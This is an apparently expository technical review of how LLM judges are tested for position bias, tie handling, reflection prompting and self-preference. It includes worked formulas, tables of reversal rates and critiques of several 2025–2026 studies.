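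Their first measure, repetition stability (RS), uses repeats only. For each prompt, it takes the share of trials that returned the most common verdict, then averages over the *N* prompts:

RS = (1 / *N*) × Σ (count of the most common verdict / number of trials)

Position consistency (PC) uses swaps:

PC = pairs with the same result in both orders / all valid pairs

The third measure, preference fairness (PF), shows which slot gains from the reversals. Let *F* be the number of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot both times and *R* the number in which it picks the second slot both times. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the reversals:

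raw PF = *R* × *R* / (*R* + *F*) − *F* × *F* / (*R* + *F*)

They then rescale the result to run from −1 (every pair reverses towards the first slot) to +1 (every pair reverses towards the second). The formula's numerator is *R*² − *F*², so the raw score simplifies to *R* − *F*, and under forced choice the rescaled score is (*R* − *F*) / *n* for *n* pairs. In a self-preference test, this is the backward score minus the forward score.

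To measure repetition stability, Shi and colleagues ran a sample of prompts three times each at temperature 1. Most judges scored above 0.85, and they concluded that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. But 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that chose between the two options at random would score 0.75 on average. With only two options, at least two of the three verdicts must agree.

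A more useful figure is the same-order change rate, the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. When three trials split two to one, the most common verdict has a share of 2/3, and two of the three pairs of trials disagree. Ignoring three-way splits, the rate is therefore 2 × (1 − RS). The last two columns below come from this formula and from 1 − PC.

| Judge and benchmark | RS | PC | PF | Changes on repeat | Changes on swap |
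|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | about 0% | 24% |
| o1-mini, MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 20% | 24% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude-3-Haiku, DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 20% | 77% |
| Llama-4-Scout, DevBench | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4% | 88% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same position consistency on MT-Bench, but for different reasons. GPT-4o hardly ever changed its verdict when a trial was repeated, so order accounts for nearly all of its reversals when the answers were swapped. o1-mini changed about 20% of its verdicts on repeats alone, so most of its reversals could be random variation. This comparison is rough because the repeats covered only a sample of the pairs.

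Claude-3.5-Sonnet also has a consistency of 0.76 on DevBench, but nearly all its reversals favoured the second slot. For Llama-4-Scout, from a supplementary set of open models, every reversal favoured the second slot, since its PC and PF add up to 1. On MT-Bench the same model had a consistency of 0.79 and almost no preference for either slot. The prompt's layout can matter too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that reversal rates varied with placement as well as with the judge.

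Missing verdicts can also distort these measures. On DevBench, Gemini-1.5-flash failed to return a usable verdict on 96% of the prompts, yet its position consistency of 0.92 looks like the best result in the main comparison.

### Why close pairs are the hardest to test

Shi and colleagues found that judges reverse their verdicts more often when two answers are close in quality. They measured the quality gap between two models as the distance of the win rate from one half, counting ties and reversals as half a win, and found that consistency rose with this gap for every judge. In their statistical model of consistency on MT-Bench, removing the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as removing the judge's identity. The gap predicted which slot a judge favoured much less well. Removing it from the corresponding model of preference fairness increased the unexplained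 variation by only 1.5%.

The relationship between the measured gap and position consistency is partly built into the measure. A judge that reverses every verdict when the answers are swapped gives each model a win rate of one half, so the gap is zero whatever the answers are. More generally, the gap cannot exceed half the position consistency. The gap must therefore be small when consistency is low, even if people would see a large difference between the answers.

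Better evidence comes from a test that controls how close the answers are in quality before the judge sees them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of clearly different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set. When the answer order was swapped, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard set.

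Judges do not always reverse more often on harder questions. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers. The median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed about 40% less often on JudgeBench. A hard question can still have one plainly right answer for a judge able to solve it.

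Close pairs are still the best place to look for self-preference. If the opponent's answer is clearly wrong, a fair judge and a slightly biased one will both pick the own answer when it is right. Easier pairs would therefore reduce the order effect only by making self-preference harder to see as well. (Finding pairs of equal quality is a separate problem.)

### What the SAGE and coin-flip figures measure

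The SAGE rates mentioned earlier, 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B, come from a separate check on 1,120 pairs. Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 44.4% of those pairs. The researchers called this inconsistency position bias, although they describe the suite's own measure of inconsistency as a mixture of position bias and randomness. The check allowed ties, so a verdict that changed from a win to a tie also counted as inconsistent.

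Qwen3-4B received almost the same overall inconsistency score in each of ten complete runs of SAGE. The average is therefore reproducible, which is useful for ranking judges. Individual verdicts could still be unstable, since an average over thousands of pairs would barely change between runs even if many of the reversals were random.

In the suite's human comparison, twenty graduate students judged pairs from 50 questions, with different people seeing the two orders. Their inconsistency was 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard one, but besides order effects and random variation, those figures also include ordinary disagreement between readers.

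*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far more repeats on far fewer questions. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a question and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that model's majority verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of questions produced most of the instability. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

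Answer A, which the paper calls the first-presented answer, won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (*p* = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (*p* = 0.458). Yagubyan interprets the GPT-4o-mini result as a bias towards the first slot. However, GPT-4o-mini always wrote answer A and GPT-4o always wrote its opponent. The paper also says that the order was random across trials, so it is unclear whether A marks the slot or the writer. The 21 wins suggest position bias if A marks the first slot, but if it marks GPT-4o-mini's answer, they suggest that the judge preferred its own writing or that its answers were better. The paper acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

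A second difficulty is that each question's 50 trials include both orders, chosen at random, so departures from the majority verdict can reflect order effects as well as random variation. If the labels moved with the answers, a judge that always picked the first slot would split its verdicts about evenly and appear random, even though its choices were perfectly predictable. Sorting the trials by order would separate the two causes, because disagreement within an order is random variation and a difference between the orders is an order effect.

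### Subtracting the same-order change rate

The obvious correction is to subtract the rate at which verdicts change on repeats from the rate at which they change on swaps. Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs twice in forward order and twice in backward order. The two forward runs disagree on 16 pairs (8%), the two backward runs on 24 (12%), and a forward run and a backward run on 54 (27%). The average rate for repeats is 10%, so the excess due to order is 17 points. Without the repeats, the whole 27% would have looked like an effect of order.

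It is tempting to conclude that order decided 17% of the verdicts, but the excess has a different meaning. For a single pair under forced choice, let *p* be the probability that the judge picks its own answer when it comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second. If the runs are independent, the chances of disagreement are

- 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two forward runs,
- 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two backward runs,
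- *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) for one run in each order.

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², and the excess over many pairs is the average of this value. If every pair shifted equally, an excess of 17 points would correspond to a shift of 41 percentage points in the judge's probabilities, because √0.17 is about 0.41. A shift of 10 points would produce an excess of one point, which most tests could not detect.

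Repeating trials in only one order makes an order effect harder to detect. Suppose a judge chooses a given answer with probability *p* in the forward order and *q* in the swapped order. If all the repeats are forward, the disagreement rate between swapped trials exceeds the rate between repeated trials by (*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1), which can be zero or negative even when the order effect is large.

| Picks own answer when first (*p*) | Picks own answer when second (*q*) | Forward repeats disagree | Backward repeats disagree | Swapped runs disagree | Excess over forward repeats | Excess over both |
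|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 81 | 81 |
| 75% | 65% | 37.5% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 9.5% | 50% | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, moving the judge's own answer to the second slot raises its chance of winning by 45 percentage points, but a test that repeats only the forward order would show no order effect.

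Squaring also removes the direction of the effect. If order favours the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot equally on the other half, the excess may be large while the self-preference score is the same in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives an example with political-science material. Repeats gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, and swaps reversed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. The judge favoured the second slot in the first study but showed almost no slot preference in the other. A self-preference test therefore needs to report the forward and backward scores alongside the excess.

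Comparing the amount of noise in each order is also not enough to rule out an order effect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times in each order on answers from two Gemini models. Repeats disagreed 2.86% of the time in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. Ayyagari took this to rule out position bias for that pair of models. But a judge that always picked the first slot would have equally low noise in both orders, and a clearly better model can win overall despite a considerable slot effect. Ayyagari acknowledges that the difference in quality may have hidden an effect on close pairs.

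Repeats can also understate the noise if the service returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari, who found disagreement rates from 0.13% to 9.7% across four judges at temperature zero, noted that this may sometimes have happened. A swapped prompt is new text, so stored replies could lower the repeat rate without lowering the swap rate. Subtracting the repeat rate from the swap rate would then exaggerate the order effect. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with stored replies turned off.

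Even if a judge would always give the same verdict on an identical prompt, some reversals after a swap may not show a preference for a slot. The judge may be so close to indifferent that any harmless edit to the prompt, including a swap, would change its verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A run with reworded instructions and the original answer order would help to estimate how many reversals are due to this sensitivity.

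If all the forward runs come first and the backward runs follow days later, a change in the service could look like an order effect. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes this problem in its initial experiment and addresses it in a replication with a balanced schedule. Repeats need balanced scheduling too, because two forward runs made a minute apart are a poor baseline for a backward run made the following week.

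## Moving the article and allowing ties: a 2026 study of summary judges

Changing the prompt may change how often a judge reverses its verdicts and which slot it favors. Zarei, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They moved the source text within the prompt, added a tie option, and had the judges write an analysis before choosing. One of the judges had also written some of the summaries, which allowed a small test of self-preference.

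The team took 200 articles from the Guardian's science section, published between July and October 2025, after the models' training data ended. Four models with publicly available weights summarized every article: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b.

Each of the 200 articles had four summaries, which make six pairs, so each judge compared 1,200 pairs. It judged every pair in both orders, with the article above the summaries and again with the article below them. The four judges and two layouts give eight combinations. No person rated the summaries, so the experiment can show that a verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the summaries, but not which verdicts were right.

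### Equalizing length first

When the judges compared the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the time. The target length was a tenth of the article's, give or take 10%. GPT-OSS-120b met it in 60% of its first drafts and GLM-4.5-Air in 7%, and GLM's median draft was less than a quarter of the target length. A judge that simply preferred longer text would have favoured GPT-OSS's drafts over GLM's, which would have looked like self-preference if the judge were GPT-OSS.

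To remove this difference in length, the researchers used a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine. A program counts the words in a draft and gives the model the number over or under the target, and the model revises until the draft fits. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. After this step, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and the winner was on average one word longer than the loser, compared with 13 or 14 words before.

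A longer summary may contain more of what matters, so the drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on the same pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators also favored longer answers, choosing them 60.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the judges. On overall quality, the judges favored longer answers no more than the annotators did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Two summaries that both fit the Guardian target differ in length by at most about 22%, so the length control should have removed most of any excess preference for longer summaries.

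### The favoured slot is next to the article

Under forced choice, the judges reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. The table divides the reversals by the slot that gained.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.25% | 1.00% | 7.17% | 25.50% |
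| GPT-4o-mini | 10.67% | 17.33% | 10.17% | 35.75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.42% | 11.67% | 8.42% | 40.17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.25% | 5.92% | 11.33% | 12.33% |

DeepSeek strongly favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when the summaries came first. Judges favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight settings, all except GPT-4o-mini with the article first. One of these seven leans, GPT-OSS's with the summaries first, was very weak, amounting to 12 pairs out of 1,200, which chance could easily produce.

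Closeness to the final question can't explain the pattern. The question comes at the end of both prompts, so the second summary is always nearer to it, yet three of the four judges favoured the first slot when the article came first. Two layouts are too few to establish that closeness to the article is the cause. Putting the article between the two summaries would test this, because both slots would then be next to it and the preference for one slot should largely disappear if it is the cause.

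Whether the article or the summaries come first can change the direction of the error in a self-preference test. For DeepSeek, the gap between the forward and backward scores would be 51 points in favour of the first slot with the article first, and 18 points in favour of the second slot with the summaries first. An experimenter who always put DeepSeek's own answer in the first slot would therefore overstate its self-preference when the article came first and understate it when the summaries did.

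Running both orders removes that error, but the layout still affects how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and the best layout varies by judge. DeepSeek was consistent on 47% of pairs with the article first and 67% with the summaries first. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini were much more consistent with the article first, and GPT-OSS was about equally consistent either way.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see which summary is better. To look for signs of this, they measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, using a score on which 1 means practically the same meaning. The average was 0.876 for pairs with reversed verdicts and 0.868 for the others, a negligible difference. This doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't count much against it either, because similarity is a poor substitute for closeness in quality.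 Two summaries may be equally good while covering different facts, or nearly identical except for one serious error.

The team also checked whether a judge's order-consistent verdicts contradicted one another, as they would if it preferred summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among groups of three summaries with consistent verdicts on all three pairs, at most 1.7% contained such a circle. The verdicts that survive a swap are thus coherent, but they could still unfairly favor the judge's own summaries, since a judge that always ranked its own summary first could also avoid circles.

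### Why a tie option can raise disagreement

If judges choose by position when they can't otherwise decide, allowing ties should reduce the effect of position. Each pair is judged in both orders, with three possible verdicts each time, so there are nine possible combinations, which fall into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Verdicts in the two orders | Order-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | the same summary wins twice | yes |
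| Strict reversal | the same slot wins twice | no |
| Tie/preference disagreement | a tie in one order, a winner in the other | no |
| Stable abstention | a tie twice | yes |

Winner coverage is the share of pairs with a consistent winner. Total order disagreement is the share with either a strict reversal or a tie in one order and a preference in the other. Forced choice doesn't allow ties, so total disagreement equals the reversal rate.

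Adding a tie option to the basic prompt reduced strict reversals in seven of the eight settings but increased total disagreement in six. In a typical case, GPT-5-mini with the article first, strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

Part of this increase is a matter of arithmetic, as the earlier model of a deterministic judge shows. There, *s* was the own answer's advantage and *b* the advantage of the first slot. Suppose the judge now declares a tie whenever the combined advantage, *s* + *b* or *s* − *b*, lies between −*t* and *t*. If *t* is smaller than *b*, the outcome depends on the size of *s*, ignoring its sign:

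- below *b* − *t*, a strict reversal,
- between *b* − *t* and *b* + *t*, a tie/preference disagreement,
- above *b* + *t*, a consistent winner.

With *b* = 1 and forced choice, the judge reverses its verdict whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. With a tie zone of *t* = 0.5, strict reversals occur only between −0.5 and 0.5, but total disagreement extends from −1.5 to 1.5, even though the slot effect is unchanged. When *s* is between 1 and 1.5, the same answer wins in both orders under forced choice, but once ties are allowed, it wins only when the slot helps it.

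Stable abstention requires *t* to be larger than *b* and occurs when *s* is between −(*t* − *b*) and *t* − *b*. A judge that rarely calls ties will therefore turn some reversals into half-ties without settling many pairs. This also means that a total disagreement rate from a test with ties is not comparable with a reversal rate from a test without them.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why DeepSeek's disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the article first, because the model had declared a tie on only one of the 1,200 pairs. Besides omitting the tie option, the forced-choice prompt included an instruction to choose even when the summaries seemed very close. This wording was apparently enough to raise the first slot's share of DeepSeek's verdicts from 75.6% to 84.5%.

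Judges also differ greatly in how often they declare ties. With the article first, ties made up 26% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts and practically none of DeepSeek's. A model's rate can also change with its settings. In a smaller run, GPT-OSS declared ties in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. Ties tended to occur when the two items in a pair were more similar. Pairs that received a tie in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs that received a winner both times, a clearer separation than between reversed and consistent pairs.

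Stronger judges have the same difficulty. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Its error rate counts every verdict that changed when the two answers were swapped, including a tie that became a win. The rate averaged 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%. Because it combines changes involving ties with full reversals, it doesn't measure how often a judge switched from preferring one answer to preferring the other.

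*BayesJudge* gives a short proof that forced-choice results can't show how often a judge would have declared a tie. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 60% of forced choices. It may prefer its own answer in 60% of pairs and the opponent's in 40%. Or it may prefer its own answer in 30% of pairs and the opponent's in 20%, see no difference in the remaining half, and split that half in the same 60:40 proportion. The results would be identical, although the judge in the second case has a preference in only half as many pairs.

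### Writing an analysis before comparing

The second remedy, reflection, comes from *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a method for ranking models by how well their answers fit a written set of values. The judge first analyses each answer on its own, without scoring it. It then receives both answers with both analyses and compares them. Since the judge writes each analysis before it sees the other answer, answer order can affect only the comparison.

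In Chang and colleagues' own test, which excluded ties, reflection reduced reversals for all five judges. GPT-4.1 Nano's reversal rate fell from 45% to 27% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 42% to 28%. Chang and colleagues allowed ties in the comparisons used for their rankings, then recoded every strict reversal as a tie. A tie in that data may be the judge's own verdict or a replacement for two contradictory verdicts, and these mean different things in a test of self-preference.

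Zarei and colleagues adapted the method to summaries. Their judges compared each pair separately on four criteria: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The team ran this with and without reflection and with and without ties. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, total disagreement was

- 82.2% with neither,
- 61.1% with ties alone,
- 63.2% with reflection alone,
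- 36.4% with both.

Combining reflection with ties gave the lowest disagreement rate in all eight settings, reducing it by 44% to 65%. Neither was dependable alone. Reflection without ties increased disagreement in three settings. For example, GPT-OSS's rate rose from 32.8% to 40.9% with the article first.

Those reductions are relative to criterion-by-criterion judging with neither remedy, which was usually less consistent than the basic prompt. Measured against the basic forced-choice prompt, the gains vary more. DeepSeek's disagreement with the article first fell from 53.2% to 18.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. (The comparison is loose, since one prompt asks for an overall preference and the other for four separate verdicts.)

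Most of the new consistency came from ties. With both remedies, the judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs and declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67%, despite instructions to use ties sparingly. With reflection but no tie option, they had picked the same winner in both orders on 37% to 73% of pairs.

Averaging across criteria hides a large difference between them. With the article first, GPT-OSS found a consistent winner in 66% of pairs and a stable tie in 6% on informativeness, compared with 8% and 88% on fluency. The models being compared all write fluent English, so many of the fluency ties are probably right, but these ties make the judge look steadier without showing that it can handle a difficult comparison. Across the eight settings, the median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness and 4.0% on fluency.

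To see how far the remaining choices depended on position, the researchers calculated a tie-adjusted bias:

tie-adjusted bias = strict reversals ÷ (strict reversals + consistent winners)

A judge that named winners at random would score 50%. With both remedies, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS scored between 7% and 21%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 42% with the article first and 51% with the summaries first. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, its choices were hardly more consistent than random choices. Its total disagreement fell mainly because it named a winner less often.

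No person judged the summaries, so it is unknown whether the ties were correct. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, show that a judge can call a tie when one answer is better. They tested increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and source labels, using 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one omitted or weakened a step in its evidence. Two annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and called the rest ties. GPT-5.5 chose it in only 2.0% of its verdicts under the strictest prompt, which the researchers included as a stress test. All three commercial judges still recognized plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed this problem.

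Ties can hide self-preference in the same way. If the opponent's answer is slightly better, a judge that mildly favours its own answer may declare a tie instead of a loss. Neither a score that excludes ties nor winner coverage will show this. The experimenter needs to know how often the judge declares a tie when the gold label favours the opponent.

### GPT-OSS-120b as judge of its own summaries

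GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that both wrote and judged summaries. Zarei and colleagues calculated how often its summaries beat those of the other three models when GPT-OSS was the judge, then calculated the same win rate from the other three judges' verdicts, which here replace a gold label. Both figures combine the two orders and come from the basic prompt, without reflection.

| Prompt and layout | GPT-OSS as judge | Other three judges | Difference in points |
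|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, article first | 55.1% | 55.3% | −0.2 |
| Forced choice, summaries first | 53.7% | 54.8% | −1.1 |
| Ties allowed, article first | 52.1% | 53.5% | −1.5 |
| Ties allowed, summaries first | 53.0% | 52.9% | +0.1 |

GPT-OSS did not favour its own summaries by this measure. None of the four differences is statistically significant, and three are against its own summaries.

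For comparison, the researchers repeated the calculation for all 16 combinations of judge and summarizer. A judge's win rate for a given model differed from the other judges' by 5.5 to 6.0 points on average and by as much as 15.5 points. The largest gaps occurred when judges rated another model's summaries. GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen's summaries 13 to 16 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-OSS rated them 10 to 15 points lower. Viewed alone, a 10-point gap in GPT-OSS's verdicts on its own work would have looked like strong self-preference, but gaps of that size also arise between unrelated models.

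In the two runs that allowed ties, the researchers excluded ties from the win rate. Like discarding reversed verdicts, this moves a win rate further from 50% than counting each tie as half a win would. It could also hide a judge's reluctance to declare a tie when its own summary is involved, but the researchers found that GPT-OSS declared ties slightly more often on pairs that included its own summaries, by 3.1 points with the article first and 0.8 with the summaries first. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini showed almost the same increase on those pairs, so the increase in that run probably came from the summaries themselves and not from who wrote them.

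Position bias doesn't seem to have hidden a self-preference either. Reversals pull win rates towards 50%, and the other three judges reversed more verdicts than GPT-OSS did. Correcting for this with the earlier formula, and assuming these pairs had typical reversal rates, moves the result further from self-preference. With the article first, the corrected win rates are 56.8% for GPT-OSS and 58.3% for the other judges. With the summaries first, they are 54.8% and 58.3%.

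Zarei and colleagues present this as a null result for their own setting, not as evidence against self-preference in general. They tested one self-judging model, had no human ratings and matched the summaries for length. They also say the design could detect an effect as large as the ordinary differences between judges, but not a smaller one. If GPT-OSS favoured its own work by five points but disliked some feature of those summaries by five points, the two effects would cancel out. Matching length also removes any self-preference that comes from a model preferring answers of the length it tends to write.

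The choice of comparison judges is another weakness, because two of the three, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, come from OpenAI, which also made GPT-OSS. If they shared a preference for GPT-OSS's style, their verdicts would raise the benchmark and hide the same preference in GPT-OSS. There is some evidence of such family preferences. Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11.0 points, the largest effect in their experiment, although GPT-4o-mini was 7.0 points less favourable to GPT-4's answers than expected.

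Pooling the opponents could also hide self-preference that varies by opponent. Under forced choice, a judge's win rates for the four summarizers must average 50%, so if it rates one model lower than other judges do, it must rate others higher. GPT-OSS rated Qwen at least 10 points lower than other judges did and itself about the same, so it must have rated Kimi and GLM higher, by at least 10 points combined. It may therefore have favoured its own summaries against Qwen's, but Kimi's and GLM's against its own. Win rates for each opponent would show whether it did.

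A second test of GPT-OSS-120b has a more ambiguous result. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, GPT-OSS gave itself a pass rate 2.8 points higher than two other judges gave it. But it also rated other weak models higher than those judges did, by 3.9 points for Qwen3.5 4B, and strong ones lower, by 3.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. *ComplexIF* concludes that GPT-OSS compresses the scale towards the middle and shows no clear sign of self-preference. Yet compression explains only part of the 2.8 points. A straight line fitted to the 13 other models predicts that a model with GPT-OSS's pass rate would gain about 1.1 points. The remaining 1.7 points are about twice the largest departure from that line among the other models. This hints at a small self-preference, but one model's result is weak evidence.

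Other judges and tasks have produced much larger effects. Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge with human annotators and control judges. They tested twelve pairings of a judge with its own or a related model, and nine showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while LLaMA-3.3-70B rated its own 3.2 points lower than expected. The average effect was 5.7 points on overall quality and 1.7 on safety, where people usually saw no difference between the answers. One annotator assigned each human label and a second person reviewed it, so some of the variation between pairings may be noise.

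In the medical study described earlier, Ansari and colleagues found that all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. The measured bias could still depend on whether the verdicts were ranks or scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but was biased against them on a measure based on scores.

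## Choosing pairs so that quality cannot explain the verdict

A perfectly fair judge can get almost any self-preference score, depending on its opponent. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems and, as a judge, always recognizes a correct answer. It declares a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. Against an opponent that solves 20 of the problems, its own answer is the only correct one on about 64, so it scores 64%. Against an opponent that solves 90, it scores 8%. (Both figures assume that the two models' successes are unrelated.)

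Real self-preference scores vary just as much with the opponent. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that, on 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B and 15.8% of those with GPT-4o. The test allowed ties, so the low score does not necessarily mean that Qwen preferred GPT-4o's answers.

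Averaging over several opponents does not solve the problem, because a strong model beats most of them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge saw its own answers, so the bias being measured was a preference for the judge's family. The obvious measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the others. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi looked unbiased, at −0.4. But the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers.

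Their remedy is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did, although the Yi judge slightly preferred other families' answers overall. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

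The algebra is short. Write a judge's support for a family as ½ + *q* + *g*, where *q* is the family's general strength and *g* is the extra support from this particular judge. With four families and four judges, the two comparisons give

- (4/3) × (*q* + *g*) for one judge's own family against the other families,
- (4/3) × *g* for one family's own judge against the other judges.

Only the second is unaffected by answer quality. It still depends on how the experimenter scores reversals, where the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap positions. Reversals made up 55.4% of pairs here and counted as half a win for each side. Excluding them raised the average surplus from 6.7 to 21.1 points. Dividing the same surplus among the remaining 44.6% of pairs would raise it to only 15 points. The rest of the increase probably comes from a changed mix of judges, since Gemma reversed 78.8% of its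 verdicts and Qwen 42.1%, so the exclusion removed a larger share of Gemma's pairs.

### Questions with an answer key

An answer key removes the need for other judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the programming tasks in MBPP+, where tests show whether the code works. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

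Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If it picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other, the winner stood. If it picked different winners, the result was a tie. Letting the winner stand in the first case makes sense under the deterministic model used earlier, because when an answer's position turns a win into a tie, the remaining win goes to the answer the judge prefers.

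The analysis then turns to pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. Two measures separate deserved from harmful self-preference:

- deserved share = own-answer wins in which the own answer is correct ÷ all own-answer wins in these pairs,
- harmful rate = own-answer wins in which the own answer is wrong ÷ all of these pairs in which the own answer is wrong.

In the earlier example, with 55 deserved wins out of 60 and 15 undeserved wins out of 40, the deserved share is 55/70 (79%) and the harmful rate is 15/40 (38%). The self-preference score in the next table covers all pairs, including those where both answers are right or both are wrong. Each figure is an average over the seven opponents.

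| Judge | Task | Self-preference score | Deserved share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | mathematics | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | facts | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | mathematics | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | facts | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | code | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
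| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | code | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour their own answers because those answers are better. They also find that strong models are wrong less often, but when they are wrong, they tend to favour their own answers more than weaker models do. The pattern was clearest in mathematics and factual questions and weaker in code.

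The deserved share only weakly supports the reassuring half of that conclusion, because a high share mainly shows that the model answers well. If a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs with one correct answer and always picks its own answer when judging, its deserved share is 95%. Its harmful rate is 100%, because it also picks itself in all five pairs where it is wrong.

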